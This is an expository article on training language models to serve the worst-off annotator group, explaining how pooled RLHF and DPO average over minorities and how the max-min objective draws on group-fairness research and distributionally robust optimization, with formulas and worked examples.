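# Training language models for the worst-off group: what preference learning took from algorithmic fairness, robust optimization and AI safety

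## How preference training averages people, and what happens to a minority

When developers fine-tune a language model on human judgements, they ordinarily look for the model that does best on average over everyone who supplied judgements. A developer training for the worst-off group instead looks for the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst. The two best-known versions of this approach come from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Both change a standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), at the point where it merges many people's judgements into one.

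### The standard procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of RLHF for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. First, annotators write good responses to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This gives a reference model. Next, annotators compare responses that the model has generated for the same prompt, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly.

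Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors as annotators, and the data for their reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. They wrote that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own annotators and researchers, rather than to human values in general. They left open how the model would behave on inputs where people disagree.

To get from comparisons to scores, the developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

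$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. A preference probability $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only gaps, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

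In the last step the developers treat the language model as a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty: the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, times a weight $\beta$. Developers want the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution,

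$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so each response keeps its reference probability, scaled up or down by its reward. With a small $\beta$, modest differences in reward become very large differences in probability.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run this solution backwards. If every reward function has a best policy, then every policy has a reward function for which it is best, namely $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

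$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer minimizes the loss over the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO makes the same assumption about how people choose as before, so it inherits any problems that assumption causes.

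### What a pooled reward model learns

Nothing in these formulas carries the identity of the annotator. Suppose, though, that the annotators fall into groups, that group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons, and that its members prefer A to B with probability $p_u$. A comparison picked at random from the pool then favours A with probability

$$\bar p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

If the reward model predicts probability $q$, its expected loss on this pair is $-\bar p \ln q - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = \bar p$. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same result for whole preference distributions, where the best fit to pooled data is the population-weighted mixture of the groups' preferences. The weights depend on who annotated the data, and the annotators may not be representative of the model's users.

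If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The fitted reward gap between the two responses is then ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, while the majority's gap is about 2.2 and the minority's is about −2.2. The fitted gap therefore understates how much the majority prefers A and has the wrong sign for the minority.

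A policy trained on that reward, with equal reference probabilities for A and B and a KL weight of 1, favors A by odds of $e^{1.05}$, about 2.85 to 1, so it produces A 74% of the time. A policy trained for the minority alone would produce A 10% of the time.

That is a mild outcome, and it depends on the settings. Lowering the KL weight to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so the policy produces B about once in 35,000 responses, although more than a quarter of comparisons favoured it. If the weight stays at 1 but the reference model already produces A 90% of the time, the trained policy produces it 96% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) study this second source of imbalance in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that the reference model can pass its bias to the trained policy through the KL penalty even when the reward model represents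 human preferences perfectly, and that in extreme cases the minority's preferred response almost disappears, which they call preference collapse. With no penalty, a split of 51 to 49 among annotators is enough to make the best policy produce the majority's choice every time.

Disagreement on this scale is common. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early RLHF projects, both of which used trained annotators. Some of this disagreement is surely carelessness or noise, which averaging ought to remove. But a pooled reward model cannot distinguish noise from a group of people who want something else.

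Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups of users with different preferences. They fitted a single reward model to the pooled comparisons while varying the ratio of the groups, and checked how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
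| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. When the majority outnumbers the minority two to one, the reward model already scores slightly below that for the minority. Most of the drop in the minority's score occurs between equal group sizes and this ratio, while the majority gains little. These figures come from one pair of artificial groups, so the exact values deserve little weight, but there is similar evidence from real annotators. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites studies in which models systematically mispredicted minority annotators even where they predicted the majority well.

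In a smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews on preference data, 80% of which favoured positive sentiment and 20% brevity. The trained model wrote positive, wordy reviews. The minority lost out even though the two groups' preferences did not really conflict. The majority had shown almost no concern about length, so a short positive review would have suited everybody.

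### Counting choices and weighing interests

"Averaging" is a loose term here. A pooled reward model averages people's choices, and a choice between two responses does not record how much the person cares.

One reward gap can reproduce any pooled probability when there are only two responses, but with three, a single set of rewards often can't reproduce all the pooled probabilities. If the example also includes a response C, which the majority ranks as far below B as B is below A, and the minority reverses the whole order, then the pool prefers A to B with probability 0.74, and B to C with the same probability. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched both values would have to give A over C a probability of 0.89, but the pooled probability is 0.79. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that some mixtures of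 Bradley-Terry models fit no single Bradley-Terry model, so training can only produce a compromise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The paper's example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may decide whether the other 20% can afford college. Mentioning the grant therefore has the higher average benefit, but most of the pooled comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

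In a similar example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly favour one response (reward 1 against 0.5), and the remaining 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The offensive response has an average reward of −0.1, well below the other response's 0.5, yet it wins about 56% of comparisons, and DPO ranks it first. The paper also shows that the ranking can depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. In one example, raising the share of an unrelated third response from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two, and more data would not fix this.

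*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, under the simplifying assumption of Gaussian features, a model fitted to everyone's pooled choices learns a weighted average of their preferences, in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices. Someone who always chooses the same way because they care a great deal therefore counts for almost nothing, while someone who wavers counts for a lot.

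This may not always be bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that a rule giving full weight to extreme preferences could let the people with the most extreme ones control the result. They also prove that no method can, in general, recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Aouad and colleagues get around this by assuming that people's preferences are spread symmetrically about the mean. Under that assumption their estimator recovers the right order, and in simulations it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But on any single pair it picks whichever option most comparisons favour, so it would also get the offensive response wrong, because preferences there are lopsided.

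There are two separate objections to pooled training. The first is that it computes the average badly because it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. The second is that even a correct average can sacrifice a minority. The 80/20 example illustrates the second objection. Both groups feel equally strongly, and the true average reward favours A by about 1.3, so computing the average more accurately would not help the 20%.

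### The max-min alternative

One response is to learn several sets of preferences instead of one. *MiCRo* (2025), for instance, models the pool as several subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, to personalize the result. This works only if the developer can tell what kind of person sent each prompt. Shirali and colleagues point out that developers often can't tell, and that they may want one policy for everybody on questions of truth or safety.

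The other response keeps one policy and changes the rule for choosing it. Write $r_u$ for the reward function of group $u$. The max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The developer finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, improves the policy for that group, and repeats. This procedure no longer uses group shares. In the 80/20 example, suppose each group's rewards are centred so that its preferred response is worth 1.1 and the other −1.1. If the policy favours A, the minority's expected reward falls below zero, and if it favours B, the majority's does, so the solution is to produce each response half the time.

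It is debatable whether that is an improvement, since the group of eighty people now has exactly as much say as the group of twenty. The result also depends on the centring, which the comparisons do not determine. If B is worth zero to both groups instead, the same formula gives a policy that produces A only 10% of the time, which is the minority's ideal, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

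The two 2024 papers also trace the rule to different sources. Chakraborty and colleagues credit the egalitarian rule of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Ramesh and colleagues build on distributionally robust optimization, work in statistics and machine learning on training a model against the worst data it might encounter. Research on algorithmic fairness and on AI safety had also dealt with related problems for years. This raises the questions of where the idea of protecting the worst-off group came from and whether it works.

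## Group fairness: from equal treatment of groups to the best outcome for the worst-off

Researchers in algorithmic fairness worked on protecting the worst-off group before the idea reached language models. They studied models that make decisions about people, such as whom to lend to or whom to release on bail. Their early criteria required some statistic to be equal across groups. Researchers turned to minimizing the worst group's error later, partly because of the results developers got when they enforced equality.

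### Parity criteria

Let $Y$ be the true outcome (1 if an applicant would repay a loan), $\hat Y$ the model's decision and $A$ the applicant's group. A group fairness criterion is a condition on how decisions or errors may differ between groups. The simplest one, demographic parity, requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

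Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to this on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by picking reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, which may well happen if it has little data on the second group. And when repayment rates differ between the groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true outcome:

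$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

Under equalized odds, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for those who would repay. A perfect predictor meets both conditions.

Calibration applies to scores instead of decisions. If $S$ is the model's estimate of the probability that $Y = 1$, calibration within groups requires

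$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a) = s \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and score } s$$

A lender can then read a score of 0.7 the same way whichever group the applicant belongs to.

### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants with high-risk scores, the same proportion went on to reoffend in both groups. As Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the two findings are compatible, and Northpointe's makes some imbalance in the errors unavoidable. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, the proportion who reoffend, and PPV for the proportion of high-risk defendants who do. The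 false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) then satisfy

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and different base rates, they can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR. In Chouldechova's Florida data on 6,150 defendants, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool has a PPV of 60% and misses 35% of reoffenders in both groups, the formula gives an FPR of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

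Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their counterpart to equalized odds requires that people with $Y = 0$ receive the same average score, $s_0$, in both groups, and that people with $Y = 1$ receive the same average score, $s_1$. Calibration makes the average score in group $a$ equal to its base rate $p_a$, so

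$$(1 - p_a)\, s_0 + p_a\, s_1 = p_a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_0 = \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a}\,(1 - s_1)$$

When the base rates differ, this can hold for both groups only if $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Relaxing the criteria slightly doesn't help much, because they can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof assumes nothing about how the scores were computed, so it applies to human judges as well.

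### Levelling down

A developer can choose one criterion and give up the others, but a parity criterion constrains only the difference between groups, so a model that refuses everyone satisfies equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues' correction procedure shows how this can go wrong in less extreme cases. It adjusts an existing classifier's decisions, at random if necessary, until the groups' error rates match. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the classifier is wrong about 10% of both repayers and defaulters in group 1, and 30% of both in group 2. The procedure uses no new information about group 2, so it can't reduce that group's errors. The most accurate way to make the error rates match is to reverse a quarter of group 1's decisions at random, which raises that group's error rate from 10% to 30% and leaves group 2's at 30%.

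Philosophers call this levelling down. Hardt and colleagues reply that poor predictions about group 2 now reduce the lender's profit, which gives it a reason to collect better data. This helps if the lender can get such data, but until then the procedure has only made people in group 1 worse off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of a system that screens for lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, a trade-off that is probably worth it. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can still close it by changing uncertain "high risk" predictions for white patients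 to "low risk", but then more white patients go undiagnosed and Black patients don't benefit.

A fairness criterion can lead to worse performance for the better-off group without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion, and changing predictions the model was unsure about reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to raise performance for one group and lower it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with slightly larger models. Under each of the three criteria they tried, performance rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 showed the same pattern. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that these results don't prove the losses were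 unnecessary. Fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, so a reader can't tell how each group's performance changed.

The results are worse for large neural networks. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a penalty for unequal error rates. As the penalty narrowed the gap, accuracy fell for every group, including the one the model already served worst. They explain that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any errors there to equalize. Any gap comes from errors on new images, which a penalty computed on the training data can't directly correct. The penalty can still make the model less accurate, and a less accurate model often has more equal error rates. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging such models by the accuracy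 of the worst-off group.

### Rawls's difference principle

John Rawls's difference principle, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. For instance, if surgeons' high pay leads to better care for the poorest, the principle doesn't require cutting it.

Rawls intended the difference principle for the basic structure of society, not for every organization or decision. By basic structure he meant the political and economic institutions that shape people's prospects over a whole life. He measured how well off people are by their share of primary goods, which anyone has reason to want whatever their other aims: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. The principle ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality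 of opportunity, so a society may not restrict either to raise the incomes of the poor.

The machine learning version replaces all of this with an error rate. In the form that Zietlow and colleagues give, the developer looks for the classifier that solves

$$\min_{\hat Y} \; \max_{a} \; \Pr(\hat Y \neq Y \mid A = a)$$

This criterion is called minimax group error. Like Rawls's, it ranks arrangements by their worst position, regardless of how many people occupy it. It also allows inequality, as his does. In the lending example, a classifier with error rates of 10% and 30% is acceptable if no available classifier has a worst-group error below 30%.

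Minimax training leaves out much else from Rawls's theory. His least advantaged are people with poor prospects in life, whereas the worst-off group here is the one the model gets wrong most often, and these may be different people. A credit model might be least accurate for wealthy applicants with irregular incomes, and minimax training would then favour them. Counting errors also treats a loan wrongly granted and a loan wrongly refused as equally bad for the applicant. A developer could count only wrongful refusals, but a model that approves everyone would then score perfectly. The formula also has no counterpart to Rawls's two higher-ranking principles.

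Researchers sometimes use "Rawlsian" for a different rule. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete group data, formalizes Rawlsian fairness as minimizing the variance of average utility across groups. On its own, this is a parity criterion, since the variance is zero even when every group does equally badly.

### Finding the minimax model

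Minimax error doesn't by itself rule out levelling down. In the lending example, the original classifier had errors of 10% and 30%, and the adjusted one had errors of 30% and 30%. The worst group's error is 30% in both, so they rank equally under minimax. More generally, the first proposition of *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) implies that a model with equal group errors is minimax optimal if no other model reduces every group's error at once. This is because any model with a lower worst-group error would have to be better for every group.

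*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) therefore adds a second requirement. Among models with the lowest worst-group error, the chosen model must be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model is better for some group and at least as good for all the rest. This requirement favors a model with error rates of 10% and 30% for two groups over one with 30% for both.

To find such a model, give each group $a$ a weight $\mu_a$, with the weights adding up to 1, and train on the weighted sum of the groups' average losses $r_a(h)$:

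$$\min_{h} \; \sum_a \mu_a\, r_a(h)$$

Ordinary training minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' average losses, with each weight equal to the group's share of the data. Under suitable convexity conditions, every Pareto optimal model minimizes such a sum for some choice of weights, so the task is to find the right weights.

Suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ has loss $\theta^2$ on group 1 and $(1-\theta)^2 + 0.2$ on group 2, where the 0.2 is noise that no model can remove. If group 2 has weight $\mu_2$ and the two weights sum to 1, the weighted loss is lowest at $\theta = \mu_2$. When group 2 supplies 20% of the data, ordinary training gives $\theta = 0.2$ and losses of 0.04 and 0.84. Raising group 2's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 makes both losses 0.36, which is the minimax solution.

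The search is harder with many groups, but Martinez and colleagues prove a result that helps guide it. If the current model is not minimax optimal and the developer retrains with all the weight on some set of groups, at least one group in that set must end up with a loss below the current worst-group loss. Otherwise, the weighted loss would be at least as high as the current worst-group loss, and the minimax model would have a lower weighted loss, contradicting the assumption that training finds the best model for those weights. It therefore makes sense to move weight toward groups whose loss is still at or above the lowest worst-group loss found so far.

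*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) sets up the same search as a repeated game. One player fits a model to the weighted data, and the other increases the weights of the groups with the highest errors. The method also lets the developer minimize overall error while keeping every group's error under a chosen limit, which is useful when the strict minimax solution raises the other groups' errors too much.

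### Does helping the worst group close the gap?

The minimax solution gave both groups the same loss in the one-parameter example because, in convex problems, all groups with positive weight at the minimax solution have equal losses. If one of them had a lower loss, the developer could shift some weight away from it and reduce the others' losses. A gap remains only when the worst-off group's loss can't be reduced further by increasing another group's. If the noise in group 2 had been 1.2 instead of 0.2, giving that group all the weight would still have left it with a loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for group 1.

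Experimental results are mixed. The survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues reports that training for the worst case does not necessarily improve parity, but that some studies found improvements in measures such as equalized odds. It cites one of these studies for both statements.

The results of Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, show how far the two goals can come apart. They compared ordinary training with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in a version by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) that trains against the worst possible subpopulation above a given size without seeing group labels. Their own method, VFair, reduces the variance of losses across individuals while trying to keep the average loss from rising. Some of their results, all multiplied by 100:

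| Data and measure | Method | Overall | Worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, squared error (lower is better) | Ordinary | 12.9 | 19.8 | 7.3 |
| | DRO | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| | VFair | 13.0 | 19.1 | 6.6 |
| CelebA, F1 score (higher is better) | Ordinary | 91.4 | 70.2 | 19.4 |
| | DRO | 77.5 | 74.3 | 3.9 |
| | VFair | 91.9 | 75.7 | 14.4 |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. On the Law School data, DRO almost eliminated the gap but made the worst-off group worse off. Its model predicted about 0.5 for everyone, so the squared error was about 0.25 whether the true outcome was 0 or 1. On CelebA, DRO narrowed the gap and helped the worst-off group, but VFair helped that group slightly more while leaving a gap more than three times as large as DRO's. A developer would therefore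 choose DRO on CelebA only if parity mattered more than the outcome for the worst-off group.

These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and DRO had to estimate who was worst off without group labels. We therefore can't infer much from them about how minimax training performs when the groups are known. But they do show that a narrower gap is poor evidence that the worst-off group has gained, even when the method was designed to help that group.

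### From errors to preferences

Most of these methods work just as well for preferences. A developer can replace a group's classification error with a reward model's loss on that group's comparisons, or with the reward the group gets from a policy, and search for weights as before. Two policies can also be equally good for the worst-off group but differ for everyone else, just as error rates of 10% and 30% tie with error rates of 30% and 30%.

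Kleinberg and colleagues define their balance conditions relative to the "correct" answer for each person, so an error is a wrong prediction about, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. A perfect classifier would make no errors for any group, so the groups' interests conflict only because the data or the model is imperfect. Better data can reduce this conflict, which is also why Hardt and colleagues could hope that lenders would respond to equalized odds by improving their predictions.

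Annotators who disagree about which response is better may both be right about their own preferences. In the earlier 80/20 example, the pooled reward model's prediction of 0.74 gives an average loss of 0.41 for the majority and 1.24 for the minority. The minimax prediction of 0.5 gives both groups a loss of 0.69. Separate models would reduce each group's loss to 0.33, but no single prediction can reduce the worse-served group's loss below 0.69. Collecting more comparisons would make it more certain that the groups disagree, but would not remove the disagreement.

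When two groups want opposite things, the minimax prediction is a coin flip, much like the DRO model's predictions on the Law School data. Those predictions were a failure because each student had a true outcome, and ordinary training predicted it better, even for the worst-off group. Between two groups with opposite preferences, a coin flip might be a reasonable compromise. Preference data contain both situations, and a developer can't tell from the loss which one applies.

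Fairness research had a convention for handling disagreement between labelers, mostly to clean data. Zietlow and colleagues note that when two people label an image as a cat and one labels it as a dog, image datasets typically record a cat. This is sensible for photographs of animals. If a developer applied the same majority rule to preferences, the minority's choices would be treated as errors before anyone had measured how well the model served each group.

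## Distributionally robust optimization: how a model is trained against its worst group

Ramesh and colleagues built their method on distributionally robust optimization (DRO). DRO leads to the same minimax formula as fairness research, but it started from the problem of making decisions without knowing the probabilities involved.

### Planning for the worst distribution

Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, trace DRO to a 1958 paper on inventory by Herbert Scarf. A newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one, and can't return the leftovers. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. He looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the least favourable distribution that fits those two numbers. If a copy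 costs $c$ and sells for $p$, and the margin isn't so thin that ordering nothing is safer, the answer is

$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and each copy costs 1 and sells for 4, the seller should order about 117 copies. Under the least favourable distribution for that order, demand is about 83 with probability 0.75 and about 152 with probability 0.25. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, note that critics call the model too conservative because its worst cases are odd two-point distributions like this one. They reply that the seller uses the order quantity, not the distribution behind it. That is true, but an order that guards against a very unlikely distribution can still reduce profit under the likely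 ones.

In machine learning, the decision is the choice of model parameters $\theta$, and the unknown is the distribution $Q$ of the examples $z$ that the model will meet:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set, which contains the distributions the developer wants protection against. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training on the average loss. In Scarf's problem, $\mathcal{Q}$ contained every demand distribution with the given mean and standard deviation.

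### Balls and mixtures

One common choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is a ball around the training data, meaning every distribution within some distance $r$ of it. Later papers credit much of this approach to Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues, who in 2013 studied optimization problems with uncertain probabilities. One way to measure the distance from the data distribution $P$ to another distribution $Q$ is the chi-squared divergence:

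$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The divergence is zero if $Q$ gives every example the same weight as the data do, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on fewer examples. A distribution that keeps only a fraction $a$ of the examples, equally weighted, has a divergence of $1/a - 1$. A ball of radius 4 therefore contains every distribution that keeps one fifth of the examples, equally weighted, and discards the rest. The developer needs no group labels, and the ball covers groups that nobody thought to label, but it also covers groups made up of mislabeled examples.

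Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a different set, which other researchers had proposed shortly before. They assume that the data come from $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and protect against every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

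DRO with this set is called Group DRO. Each group's share of $Q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so a group that supplies 1% of the training data could make up all of $Q$. But the examples within a group keep their relative weights, so no distribution in the set can give a few odd examples more weight relative to the rest of their group.

Although the set contains infinitely many mixtures, finding the worst one for a given model is easy. If group $g$ has expected loss $L_g$, a mixture has expected loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, which is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. With losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.725, and only putting all the weight on the first group gives 0.9. So the worst mixture is a single group (or, in a tie, any mixture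 of the tied groups), and the Group DRO problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

This is the minimax group criterion from fairness research.

If the developer trained only on the worst group, the other groups' losses would rise until one of them became the worst. The minimax model in the earlier one-parameter example, for instance, needed weight on both groups.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) proves that, when all groups have the same number of examples, Group DRO is a special case of DRO over a distance-based set with suitably chosen distances.

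### Badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, connected DRO to Rawls's difference principle. They started from a feedback loop. A speech recognizer makes more mistakes with minority accents, so some speakers with those accents stop using it. The company then collects less speech in those accents, and the next version works even worse for the remaining speakers.

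In their model, $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ is the group's expected loss, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round of training,

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Ordinary training can turn a fair starting point into an unfair one. Suppose every user in one group wants the model to output $-1$, every user in the other wants $+1$, and the loss is the squared distance from what the user wants. With equal groups, ordinary training outputs 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose also that a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, where $R$ is the group's loss. If chance raises the first group's share to 55%, the output moves to $-0.1$ and the losses become 0.81 and 1.21, so 44% of the first group stay but only 30% of the second. If the total number of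 users is at its equilibrium level and the groups gain equal numbers of newcomers, the first group's share after one round is about 55.5%. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the drift continues until the model outputs what one group wants. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, even the smallest majority gets its preferred output at once, and no retention function can make the equal split stable.

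To break the loop, the developer has to keep every group's loss low, without knowing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues do this with a ball. If group $k$ supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the data, its distribution can't give any example more than $1/\alpha_k$ times the weight that the data give it. The group's distribution therefore can't be very far from the data, and Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, for a minority group, it lies within a chi-squared ball of radius

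$$r_k = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_k} - 1\right)^2$$

The worst-case loss over that ball is at least as high as the group's loss, so keeping the worst-case loss small keeps the group's loss small too. A developer needs only a lower bound on the smallest group's share to set the radius, and the ball then covers every group above that size. They also prove that if the worst-case loss stays below a threshold, no group's share falls below the bound, so the protection carries over to the next round. They concede that this condition is hard to check in practice.

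This radius is larger than necessary. For a group that makes up a fifth of the data, it is 16, although by the earlier calculation 4 would be enough. A ball of radius 16 contains every distribution that keeps just one seventeenth of the data, so the model is trained against much smaller groups than the developer intended.

In practice the developer doesn't search the ball directly. For a constant $C$ that grows with the radius, the worst-case loss equals

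$$\inf_{\eta} \left\{ C \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\max(\ell(\theta; z) - \eta,\, 0)^2\big]} + \eta \right\}$$

Training ignores every example whose loss is below a cutoff $\eta$. For the others, it squares the amount by which the loss exceeds $\eta$. The developer can treat $\eta$ as a setting to tune.

Hashimoto and colleagues first tried this on simulated data, with two clusters of users that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, one cluster lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while accuracy stayed at about 80% under DRO.

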